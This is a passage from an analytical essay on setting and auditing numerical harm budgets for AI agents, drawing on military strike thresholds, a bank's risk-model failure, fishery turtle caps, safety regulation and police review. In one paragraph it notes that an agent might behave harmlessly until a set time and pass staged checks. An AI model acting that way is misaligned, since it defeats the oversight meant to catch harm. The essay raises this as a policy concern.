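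The Pentagon's answer also weakens its case for dropping the NCV. A threshold can't work well if the predictions are wrong, and without a count of actual deaths it is hard to tell whether poor results came from the threshold or the predictions.

On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft bombed a building in the al-Jadidah neighbourhood of Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers on the second floor. The bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the previous two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known.

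A lower threshold would have helped only if someone had predicted at least some of those deaths. Reports to Central Command before the strike conflicted on whether the risk to civilians was high. An AI agent's harm budget has the same limitation, because it can count only the harm that the software predicts.

### Twenty civilians a strike

The most detailed public account of numerical limits in a recent war is a *New York Times* investigation of Israel's bombing of Gaza, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley and colleagues, 2024). It drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Israeli protocols had four levels of risk. Level Zero allowed no risk to civilians, and the next three allowed up to five, 10 and 20 civilian deaths per strike.

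In earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli officers approved many strikes only after concluding that they would hurt no civilians. Sometimes they could risk five civilian deaths, and only rarely 10 or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. The order also added the lowest-ranking fighters to the list of targets, and the military could now bomb them at home among relatives and neighbours.

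A second order, late on 8 October, came close to a harm budget because it allowed all strikes in Gaza together to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. At 20 people per strike, 25 strikes would reach the daily limit, however many officers had authority to approve more. The military leadership removed this limit two days later. After that, only individual strikes were capped, so 100 strikes at 20 people each could endanger 2,000 people.

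Military officials said they had intended the daily figure as a precaution to restrict the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at the US Military Academy, warned that mid-ranking officers might instead treat it as a quota to reach. There is no direct evidence that any of them did, and the limit was too short-lived for much evidence to accumulate. But intelligence staff were under pressure to find more targets, and five officers said the military encouraged many of these staff to propose a certain number each day.

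The military later tightened the rules. From 5 November 2023, officers could no longer endanger more than 10 civilians on their own authority when striking a low-ranking militant, unless the militant was an immediate danger to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in almost any strike, except against the most senior Hamas commanders. They could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 or fewer, a limit well above the usual one before the war.

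In August 2026 the military restricted who could approve some strikes, without setting a numerical limit. Proactive strikes on people who pose no immediate threat now need the chief of staff's personal approval, according to Israel National News' *Dramatic change in Gaza strike policy* (2026). Division and regional commanders could previously approve them. The outlet's security source expected many fewer targeted killings as a result. The change followed a political decision during negotiations with Hamas, so any fall in strikes may result as much from the negotiations as from the rule.

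### Estimating people from their phones

A cap of 20 means little unless officers know roughly how many people are in a building. According to Kingsley, they sometimes hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby or traced the phones of a building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. With so many targets, they often used a much cruder method. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone and Wi-Fi signals to estimate the share of residents who remained in each. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

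$$\text{people in building}=\text{pre-war residents}\times\text{share of sector's residents remaining}$$

On 16 November 2023 Israel bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If a fifth of the neighbourhood's residents had remained, the formula would have predicted about three people in the house. Two surviving brothers said that 52 were inside, because dozens of relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 died. The phone network had failed several hours before the strike, so even a search for individual phones might have found nobody.

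The method underestimates how many people are in a crowded house in cases like this, because the sector's average falls as people leave dangerous areas, while some of those who stay crowd together in the remaining houses. These errors do not cancel out over many strikes. The estimates could also be out of date, because hours often passed between the check and the strike. In one attack on a money changer, seven hours had passed, and the bomb killed two women after the target had left.

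US special operations officers repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the model was dangerously inaccurate, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. But according to 11 officers involved in choosing targets, the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians killed, so the people using the model had almost no way to check it. In October 2026 the military said that it assesses the results of its strikes, including unintended harm to civilians, and that this had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Reviewing selected incidents can reveal mistakes, but it does not measure how often the model's predictions were too low.

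The figures remain disputed even for one well-known strike. On 31 October 2023 Israel bombed the Jabalia refugee camp to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. A soldier who took part told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that intelligence staff expected the strike to harm 250 to 300 people, according to the Palestinian Information Center's *From "NAZA" to the Bombing Rooms* (2026), a partisan outlet's Arabic summary. The strike therefore needed the chief of staff's direct approval. The military replied that its estimates had not been in the hundreds, and that tunnels it did not know about had caused other buildings to collapse. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* puts civilian deaths at 126 to 143.

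If the soldier is right, the estimate was high enough and the fault was the chief of staff's decision to accept it, whereas the military's account implies that the approval rested on a serious underestimate. The recorded prediction would show which account is right, but the military has not published it.

### Was twenty a ceiling or a licence?

The military acknowledged to the *Times* that it had changed its rules after 7 October. It said that its forces had consistently followed the law and that the war was hardly comparable to others because of the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. A senior officer said that the leadership had believed Israel faced an existential threat. Such a threat could increase the military advantage of some strikes, but it is harder to see how it could justify the same limit of 20 for a commander and a lookout.

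The dispute resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary whose title is the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. In *'NAZA'*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe interviewing 24 soldiers for the film and conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. One anonymous interviewee says the military approved a strike that might kill 500 civilians. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the military called this "completely false" and said nobody could verify the man's role.

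Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, reports the military's statement that binding directives never gave "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative. But a drone operator told *Haaretz* that his unit could approve strikes expected to harm up to 20 uninvolved people without consulting a senior official outside the unit. Other testimony in the same report describes approval levels of zero, five, 10, 20 and 40 people, with higher ranks deciding on the larger numbers.

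Both statements could be true. An officer with authority to approve strikes that endanger up to 20 civilians still has a legal duty to decide whether each strike is proportionate. The number would be a limit on the officer's authority, as it is on Corn's reading of the NCV. But if officers in practice treated any estimate below 20 as acceptable, the number worked as an entitlement, regardless of the directives. Telling which happened would require knowing how often officers rejected strikes below the limit because the target wasn't worth the harm, and neither the *Times* nor the military gives that figure.

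The death toll is consistent with the claim that the higher limit mattered, but does not prove it. Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had recorded anywhere. The military had also expanded its target list, used very large bombs and greatly increased the number of strikes. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll even with a lower limit per strike.

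### Changing the measure instead of the risk

Failures like these can happen without the confusion of war. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in London lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened from the bank's emails and risk reports.

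The office had a $95 million limit on its value-at-risk, an estimate of the most it should lose on any day outside the worst 5%. In January 2012 the office exceeded this limit, and its trades pushed the whole bank above a separate $125 million limit for four days in a row. The bank's chief executive and chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million while the office waited for permission to use a new risk model.

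The bank adopted the new model at the end of January. The office's value-at-risk immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the trades were the same. This ended the breach and gave the traders room to take more risk. In the first three months of the year, the net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

JPMorgan's own task force later found a basic error in the new model's spreadsheets. To calculate how much certain rates had changed, the model should have divided each change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 100 to 104, the change should have been 4/102, or 3.9%, but the spreadsheet gave 4/204, or 2.0%. The error roughly halved the measured volatility and so lowered the reported risk. In May the bank went back to the old model, which raised the office's average value-at-risk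 for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget, as in the simulated purchasing fleet. An operator who would refuse to double a limit may still accept a new model that has the same effect, especially if it is presented as a technical improvement. JPMorgan had been developing its new model for some time, and the old one may have overstated some risks, so the change wasn't purely a pretext. But people who needed a lower number had a strong interest in getting the model approved, and the bank did not check it properly.

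Other measures did give warnings. The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. One measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The bank already had several limits and let traders carry on after breaking them, so more limits would not have helped.

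### Four causes of failure

The military and banking cases went wrong in four main ways:

| Cause | US NCV | Gaza thresholds | JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad estimates | Civilians in the Mosul building | Phone-based model | Spreadsheet error |
| Movable limits | Relaxed at the end of 2016 | Daily limit removed after two days | Limit raised, then model replaced |
| Automatic approval | No refusals, by Gersten's account | Little outside review of strikes under the limit | Breaches without consequences |
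| Number treated as permission | A tool for overruling lawyers | Alleged by soldiers, denied by the military | More trading once measured risk fell |

Changing a limit can be right. An operator who learns that a limit was too high should lower it, as the Israeli military did from November 2023. The problem in October was that the leadership removed the daily limit during the heaviest bombing, when a cumulative limit would have mattered most. JPMorgan likewise allowed itself more risk while it was over its limit. A rule against raising a limit during a breach would have applied to JPMorgan's case, but it would also stop an operator from correcting a limit that was plainly too low.

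Fixing one cause can make another worse. If the hospital's software refuses any disconnection above 200 user-hours, managers can no longer approve exceptions, so they have more reason to lower the harm estimates, for example by deciding that an outage at night affects fewer staff. Stricter limits therefore require closer checks on the estimates.

Bad estimates are also the hardest of the four to notice from inside the system, because an underestimate leaves a ledger that looks normal until someone counts the harm. By contrast, a manager who grants every request leaves a list of approvals, and a changed limit leaves two different numbers. Anchoring may add to the problem if an official limit makes every figure below it seem acceptable.

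### A limit that closed a fishery

A swordfish fishery in Hawaii avoided most of these failures. Its boats hang long lines of baited hooks near the surface, and the hooks sometimes catch loggerhead and leatherback turtles, which the US Endangered Species Act protects. After lawsuits shut the fishery down, the National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal regulator, reopened it in 2004 with annual caps on the number of turtles the whole fleet could catch. If the boats caught 17 loggerheads or 16 leatherbacks, the fishery would close for the rest of the year.

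The regulator closed the fishery in March 2006, after less than three months of fishing, when boats had caught 17 loggerhead turtles. It closed it again in November 2011, after boats caught 16 leatherbacks, and in March 2019, after they caught 17 loggerheads.

The limit applied to actual turtles instead of predicted ones. Any turtle that became hooked or entangled counted, even if the crew released it alive, so nobody had to guess whether it would survive. An observer from the regulator's programme went on every trip and kept the record instead of the captain. A general who approves a strike from a distance, or a trader who helps build the risk model, has much more influence over the figure that counts against the limit than the captains had.

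The regulations also left little room for automatic approval. A captain could not get a superior's permission to catch an 18th loggerhead. To raise a cap, the regulator had to propose a new rule, publish its reasons and take public comments, and opponents could challenge the result in court. The regulator raised the loggerhead cap to 46 in 2010, but environmental groups sued, and a court settlement returned the cap to 17 the next year.

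The regulator also required boats to minimise harm to turtles, even when the catch was below the cap. Boats had to use large circular hooks and fish bait, which catch fewer turtles than the older J-shaped hooks and squid. Gilman, Kobayashi and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing Sea Turtle Interactions in the Hawaii-Based Longline Swordfish Fishery*, found that catch rates fell by 90% for loggerheads and 83% for leatherbacks after the change. The gear rules probably protected more turtles than the closures did.

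The caps still moved, only more slowly and in public:

| Period | Loggerhead cap | Leatherback cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2009 | 17 | 16 |
| 2010 | 46 | 16 |
| 2011 to late 2012 | 17 | 16 |
| Late 2012 to 2018 | 34 | 26 |
| 2019 to September 2020 | 17 | 26 |
| From September 2020 | None for the fleet | 16 |

Some of these changes followed new estimates of how many losses the turtle populations could withstand, and others followed lawsuits. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the reasoning behind the higher loggerhead cap, and a settlement closed the fishery for most of 2018. In 2020 the regulator replaced the fleet's loggerhead cap with a limit of five per fishing trip. That is close to a per-action cap, since 10 trips could each catch four loggerheads without any trip reaching the limit.

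A shared cap also encourages boats to fish early. A captain who waits in port can't save part of the turtle allowance for later, because other boats can use it up and close the fishery for everyone. Agents that share one harm budget have the same incentive to act early when requests count against it in the order they arrive.

The turtle count also covered only one fishery. After a closure, boats could switch to fishing for tuna with deeper lines. Observers went on only about a fifth of those trips, and no similar turtle cap could close that fishery. Imports could also replace the missing swordfish. In *Unintended Consequences*, Rausser and colleagues (2009) estimated that the shutdown before 2004 increased the total number of turtles caught, because foreign fleets with higher catch rates supplied more of the market. A hospital could likewise undercount harm if its agent stopped disconnecting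 systems at 200 user-hours and staff then unplugged them by hand without anyone recording the outages.

Regulators weighed the fishery's value when they set the caps, but the caps did not depend on how much a given trip or year of fishing was worth. The fishery closed at the 17th loggerhead whether the boats had caught very few swordfish that year or a great many.

In Hawaii, the regulator could safely count harm after it happened because a single line rarely catches more than a few turtles, so the fleet could go only slightly over its cap before being stopped. A hospital could likewise correct the ledger after each short outage. But it would have to estimate the harm from deleting its patient records before allowing the deletion, because that one action could do more damage than years of outages.

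## Who could set the size of the budget, and by what method?

Hawaii's turtle caps were based partly on estimates of how much harm the turtle populations could withstand, but the hospital's figure of 200 user-hours has no such basis yet. Safety regulators have several methods for choosing an acceptable level of harm, and a hospital could draw on any of them.

### Matching a competent person

One method takes the people who now do the work as the standard. If $R_A$ is the agent's rate of harm and $R_H$ is theirs, the operator requires

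$$R_A \le f\,R_H$$

With $f=1$, the agent must be at least as safe as people, and with $f=0.5$, at least twice as safe. Suppose the hospital's engineers handle ten intrusions a month, and staff lose an average of 20 user-hours each time. With $f=1$, the agent's budget would be 200 user-hours a month. But if the agent also catches ten intrusions that the engineers would have missed, its budget at the same rate per intrusion would be 400 user-hours.

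The size of the budget also depends on which people the operator compares the agent with. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles, defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers must also consider, where data exist, how "competently and carefully driven" vehicles perform. That is a stricter standard, because average accident figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

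This method's main weakness is that it allows avoidable harm if people cause just as much. If a cheap change to the network would halve the agent's outages, the hospital would not have to make it as long as the agent did no more harm than the engineers.

### A fixed rate

A regulator can also set the rate directly. A footnote in the EU driving rules suggests $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. For railways, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 April 2012* (2012) measures passenger safety per kilometre and counts a serious injury as a tenth of a death.

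Limiting the rate of deaths does not limit the total, which grows with use. At $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, 1,500 vehicles that each run ten hours a day would cause about 0.55 deaths a year on average, and 100,000 vehicles would cause about 37. The EU's scheme for driverless vehicles has in effect limited the total as well as the rate, because it allows only 1,500 registrations of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) concluded that the European Commission could start to lift that limit, beginning with cars that park themselves.

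Other rates protect each person separately. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, set out three regions of risk in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*:

| A person's risk of death per year | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if reduced as far as is reasonable |
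| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". Under a separate criterion for disasters, an accident at a single major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

HSE says these figures are guidelines to interpret with common sense and that the upper limits "rarely bite". The limits were designed for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work. An older British document on nuclear risk, available from the regulator ONR, also says that different industries may need different limits.

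A hospital that adopted HSE's upper limit as its budget would therefore allow the agent to do far too much harm. If the agent exposed 20,000 patients a year to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each, it would cause two deaths a year on average. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, says that companies make mistakes of this kind.

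### As low as is reasonable

In HSE's middle region, staying under the limit is not enough. The organisation must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", often shortened to ALARP. If a precaution costs $C$ and prevents harm worth $B$, the organisation must take it as long as

$$C \le D\,B$$

The factor $D$ is above 1 because English courts, notably in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), have excused organisations from a precaution only when its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. HSE has no formula for $D$, but its nuclear inspectors used starting values of 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE does not let an organisation use a cost calculation to justify falling below established good practice.

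This method is close to the legal test of necessity, because applying it means checking whether the same activity could go ahead with less harm. The budget is then the harm that remains after every reasonable precaution.

### A price on harm

To compare $C$ with $B$, someone has to express harm in money. The usual tool is the value of a statistical life, which measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

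Britain's current figures are in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026. A death at work costs society £2,264,000, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial. An injury that keeps someone off work for at least a week costs £45,600. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends wider use of such values so that departments spend consistently on preventing deaths.

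An operator could also use the price alone, and allow any harm whose price is lower than the benefit. That would let an agent cause, on average, one death for every £2.3 million it saved. The price was meant to measure what people will spend to reduce a small risk, not what would entitle someone else to impose one. HSE makes the related criticism that weighing costs and benefits sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person. An operator that uses a price therefore also needs an upper limit on individual risk.

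### Working out the hospital's number

The hospital could combine the ALARP method with HSE's prices, starting with lost service. Suppose each user-hour of lost service costs £30, and the agent causes an average of 240 user-hours of outages a month. Dividing the network into smaller sections would cost £2,000 a month and halve the outages. The avoided outages are worth £3,600, so the hospital should do it. Dividing the network further would cost £6,000 and save another 60 user-hours, worth £1,800. With $D=2$, the hospital need not do this, because the cost is more than twice the benefit.

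That leaves an average of 120 user-hours. A ceiling of 120 would stop the agent in many ordinary months, so the hospital needs a higher one. If 19 months in 20 stay below 200, then 200 is a defensible ceiling.

Injuries need a separate calculation. Suppose the agent's disconnections would contribute to 0.02 patient deaths and 0.5 serious injuries a year. Using HSE's figure for a long absence from work as a rough price for a serious injury, this harm is worth about £68,000 a year. The hospital considers three precautions in turn, each of which would halve the harm that is left:

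| Precaution | Cost per year | Harm prevented | Cost divided by harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline copies of medication records | £20,000 | £34,000 | 0.6 |
| Backup network link for the wards | £30,000 | £17,000 | 1.8 |
| Engineer on duty every night | £80,000 | £8,500 | 9.4 |

With $D=2$, the hospital must take the first two measures. The backup link would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but its cost is not grossly disproportionate. The engineer would be required only if $D$ were 10. The remaining risk is 0.005 deaths and 0.125 serious injuries a year, so the monthly budget for serious injuries would be about 0.01.

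The hospital also has to check the risk to the patients most exposed. If half the original deaths would occur among 500 intensive-care patients, each of them starts with a risk of 1 in 50,000. That is well below the limit of 1 in 10,000, but too high for the hospital to ignore.

These results depend heavily on the first estimate. If the true figure were 0.2 deaths a year, the intensive-care patients would start with a risk of 1 in 5,000, which is unacceptable whatever the agent achieves. A night engineer would still prevent £59,000 of harm a year after the first two precautions, so the hospital would have to pay for one. An error of that size is quite possible, because few hospitals have records of deaths caused by software that disconnects their networks.

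For catastrophes, there may be no records. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human. If experience shows that all sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow $T$. This avoids estimating the harm, but it assumes that developers have already ruled out dangerous single actions. The hospital's agent can do serious damage in one step. An agent that behaved well until it was allowed a longer run would also pass every earlier stage, and Osogami notes that agents might behave harmlessly until a predetermined time.

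### What current rules demand

The main rules on autonomous systems mostly let someone else set the numerical limit on harm. Even the EU's figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour is only indicative. The manufacturer defines the criterion and may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

The official guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), explains that the manufacturer also chooses which existing services to compare its vehicle with. It can count deaths, injuries or collisions, or measure the energy of impacts. If no comparable data exist, it does not have to use data from services that differ. An approval authority then reviews the manufacturer's safety case and carries out spot checks and tests.

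The 2026 amendment did not change the indicative rate, but it gave the authority more power over self-parking cars. The authority sets the pass/fail criteria for their tests.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, sets no figure for acceptable harm. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". They must also test their systems against thresholds they have set themselves in advance. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, providers assess their own compliance.

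US military policy also relies on judgement. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area they intend, it must stop or ask for further instructions. An agent that exhausts a harm budget faces the same choice, but the weapon's limits are on time and area instead of harm.

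Government experts have discussed similar limits at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their 2023 report called on states to limit, when necessary, the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation, but it did not propose any figures.

| Rule | Figure for acceptable harm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
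| EU driving rules | $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, indicative only | Manufacturer, reviewed by an approval authority |
| EU tests for self-parking cars | None | Approval authority |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None | Mostly the provider |
| US Directive 3000.09 | None | Commanders and operators, after review by senior officials |
| UN experts' report of 2023 | None | Each state |

Limits on duration, area and scale restrict how far a mistake can spread, though they do not measure harm. They are much easier to enforce than a limit on predicted harm. If the hospital's agent can act for only two hours at a time, and only on one ward's network, it cannot shut down the whole hospital however badly it misjudges the damage, but it could still do a great deal of harm on that ward.

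### One user or thousands of copies

Even with a good method, the right budget can depend on who sets it. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in the philosophical essay *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. An artificial agent makes decisions on behalf of people, but it may be unclear whether it stands in for its individual user or for a designer or regulator who controls thousands of copies.

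In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second accident would save more lives on average, 1.5 rather than 1. Many people would still choose the certain rescue, and Thoma does not think this choice irrational or immoral.

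Now suppose a designer has to settle 100 such cases at once. Refusing the gamble then looks unreasonable, because always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

In Thoma's second example, which involves imposing harm, a self-driving car is approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person. Changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Some drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent cases, however, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes turns out worse overall is about 1 in 10,000.

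Thoma concludes that an agent acting for a single user should sometimes be cautious about risk, whereas one acting for a designer should minimise average harm. No compromise satisfies both, because each decision has to be framed from either the user's position or the designer's. This conflict also makes it harder to say that users and designers share responsibility, since each could object to answering for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position.

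She finds drawbacks in letting either users or designers decide how agents treat risk. Letting users choose their own attitude to risk respects reasonable disagreement, and users may feel responsible for what their agents do, but it will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. Letting designers decide avoids those deaths but gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make.

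The same conflict would arise if a vendor supplied its agent to 1,000 hospitals. Suppose that disconnecting a network always causes an outage of 100 user-hours, while a milder response causes no outage 95% of the time and one of 1,500 user-hours otherwise. The milder response therefore averages 75 user-hours. A single hospital might still prefer the certain loss of 100, because an outage of 1,500 could close its wards, so it has reason to want a budget that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Across all 1,000 hospitals, however, the milder response has about a 99% chance of causing fewer lost user-hours in total, so the vendor has reason to want a budget that counts only the average.

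The vendor's position depends on the cases being independent, as Thoma explicitly assumes. If one flaw makes the milder response fail everywhere at once, as can happen in a fleet, the vendor faces a 5% chance of losing 1.5 million user-hours. That is the same gamble a single hospital faces, but 1,000 times larger. A designer who considers all the cases together may therefore need to be more cautious about rare disasters than Thoma's examples suggest.

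### Do people's permissions carry over to machines?

Comparing an agent with a competent person assumes that a machine may do whatever harm a person may do. The philosopher Linda Eggert doubts this.

Her first reason is that people are allowed to favour themselves. Nobody has to give up their own life to save five strangers, so a driver in an emergency may sometimes protect themselves even if that harms others. A state, however, has to treat its citizens' lives as equally valuable. If it decides how cars are programmed, it may have to forbid a car from doing for its passengers what they would be allowed to do for themselves. The EU driving rules already do this in part, by forbidding an automated vehicle to put its passengers' lives above those of people outside or to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

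Eggert's second reason is that a weapon cannot be excused for killing innocent people, whereas soldiers are sometimes partly excused because they acted under duress or could not have known better. She therefore argues that the rules for autonomous weapons should be stricter than those for soldiers.

This is a serious problem for any budget copied from human performance. Suppose the hospital's engineers cause staff to lose 200 user-hours a month, 60 of them through mistakes made in a panic. The hospital may forgive the engineers for those 60 hours, but it has no reason to allow them to an agent that does not panic. A fair comparison would therefore start from 140.

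Eggert also points out that current AI systems do not have duties in the ordinary sense and cannot care about doing right. Many people think it wrong to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, partly because of what the act involves for the person who does it. If that part of the wrong disappears when a robot does the pushing, handing the act to a machine might seem to make it permissible. She suggests that one could avoid this conclusion by focusing on the rights of the people who would be harmed. A patient, for example, has the same claim not to lose access to treatment whether an engineer or a program cuts the connection.

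The hospital's managers do have duties, and ordinary moral principles apply to their choice of budget. They set it calmly and in advance, so they lack the excuses available to someone in an emergency. Eggert would reply that holding the managers responsible does not settle which principles they should build into the agent, a question she leaves open. Her arguments do support a stricter limit for the agent than for its human colleagues, at least where the harm people cause is excusable but not justified.

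She is less worried that nobody will be to blame when a machine causes harm. Victims can be owed compensation even if nobody is morally responsible, and she thinks it would be perverse to prefer more harm just because someone could be held responsible for it. A hospital could therefore commit to compensating anyone its agent injures, whether or not a manager was at fault.

### Should those at risk have a say?

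People other than users and designers also have a stake. In Thoma's lane example, the people who might die are a pedestrian and the occupants of another car, and none of them chose the software.

People asked beforehand would not always agree with the designer. Those equally likely to be walking or driving would want the car to change lanes, because that lowers their chance of dying, but those who always drive would be safer if it stayed in lane, since changing lanes moves the risk from pedestrians to motorists. A lower average risk is therefore easier to justify to everyone when that risk is spread evenly.

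Individual consent is impractical in a hospital because some patients are unconscious and a single refusal could stop the agent from defending everyone else. Consent through representatives is more realistic and has precedents. HSE took its criterion for accidents that kill 50 people from a study of industrial sites on Canvey Island, near London. Parliament discussed the reports, and after improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The companies that ran the sites did not make that decision, and neither did the residents directly.

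Representatives of staff and patients could decide how much worse it is to lose medication records than a booking system, which groups need protection from repeated outages, and how much risk any one patient may bear. These are questions of value, on which engineers have no special authority. The representatives would still need engineers to estimate how likely each harm is, and they could be too cautious if they heard about every outage but never about the intrusions the agent stopped.

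### When the operator sets its own limit

An operator that sets its own limit has a conflict of interest, because it gains from the agent's work while other people bear part of the harm. Even without dishonesty, the limit can end up too lenient. Under the EU driving rules, for example, a manufacturer that chooses the measure, the comparison and the target can make a reasonable case for each and still end up with a lenient standard. JPMorgan's new risk model had a similar effect when the bank needed a lower risk figure.

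Under British safety law, the organisation that creates a risk proposes how to control it, and staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) judge whether the proposal is acceptable. This uses the organisation's knowledge but leaves the decision to the regulator. It works only if the regulator has enough expertise to challenge the organisation's estimates, which is doubtful for AI agents that change every few months.

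Vendors can also be biased towards setting the budget too low. If courts made a vendor pay for every outage its agent caused, but not for intrusions the agent failed to stop, the vendor would want a budget close to zero. Such a budget would look safe but leave hospitals exposed to ransomware.

It would be sensible to give each decision to whoever is accountable for its consequences. A health regulator could set the limit on injuries, since these fall on patients. The hospital's board, advised by staff and patients, could set the budget for lost service, because needless outages and successful attacks both harm the hospital. The vendor can see failures across many hospitals, so it should be able to temporarily lower a limit when it finds a fault, but not to raise a limit that a hospital has set.

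## How could a harm budget be audited?

Whoever sets the hospital's limit, someone must later check whether the agent kept to it. The ledger is not enough for this because it records only predicted harm. The armed forces in the earlier cases rarely compared their predictions with the deaths that followed. Police forces have a procedure for examining harm after the event, and much of it would work for an AI agent.

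### How police forces review harm

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) outlines the procedure. Officers may use force only when other means don't work or have no prospect of working, and the force must be proportionate to the offence and to their objective. If it injures or kills someone, they must promptly report it to their superiors. After a death or serious injury, the authorities responsible for review must also promptly receive a detailed report. The people harmed, or their families, must have access to an independent process.

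Under a further principle, superiors are responsible if they should have known about unlawful force and did not do everything in their power to stop it. Another requires governments to protect officers who report a colleague's unlawful force.

*Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (Carton, Helsby and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department in North Carolina handles these reports. The department opens an internal affairs record whenever an officer uses force or someone complains, and a supervisor then rules on whether the force was justified. Many US departments send serious cases to a review board of senior officers, sometimes with civilian members, which examines reports, witness statements and recordings. In Charlotte, almost all cases are settled inside the department. Carton and colleagues add that officers sometimes fail to record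 events faithfully, although the department punishes those who don't report.

### Judging by what was known at the time

A reviewer who knows how an incident ended may blame an officer for missing something that nobody could have seen. US courts guard against this with a rule from *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 case reproduced on FindLaw. Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out. A Charlotte police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers handcuffed Graham, ignored his friend's explanation and threw Graham headfirst into a police car. He suffered a broken foot, and it turned out that nothing had happened in the shop.

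The Supreme Court held that courts must judge force from "the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene", without hindsight. The officer's intentions, good or bad, do not affect whether the force was lawful.

This rule left room for disagreement about how far back a court should look, which the U.S. Supreme Court addressed in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid road tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill, and two seconds later he fired the first of two shots that killed Barnes. The lower courts found the shooting lawful because they considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life.

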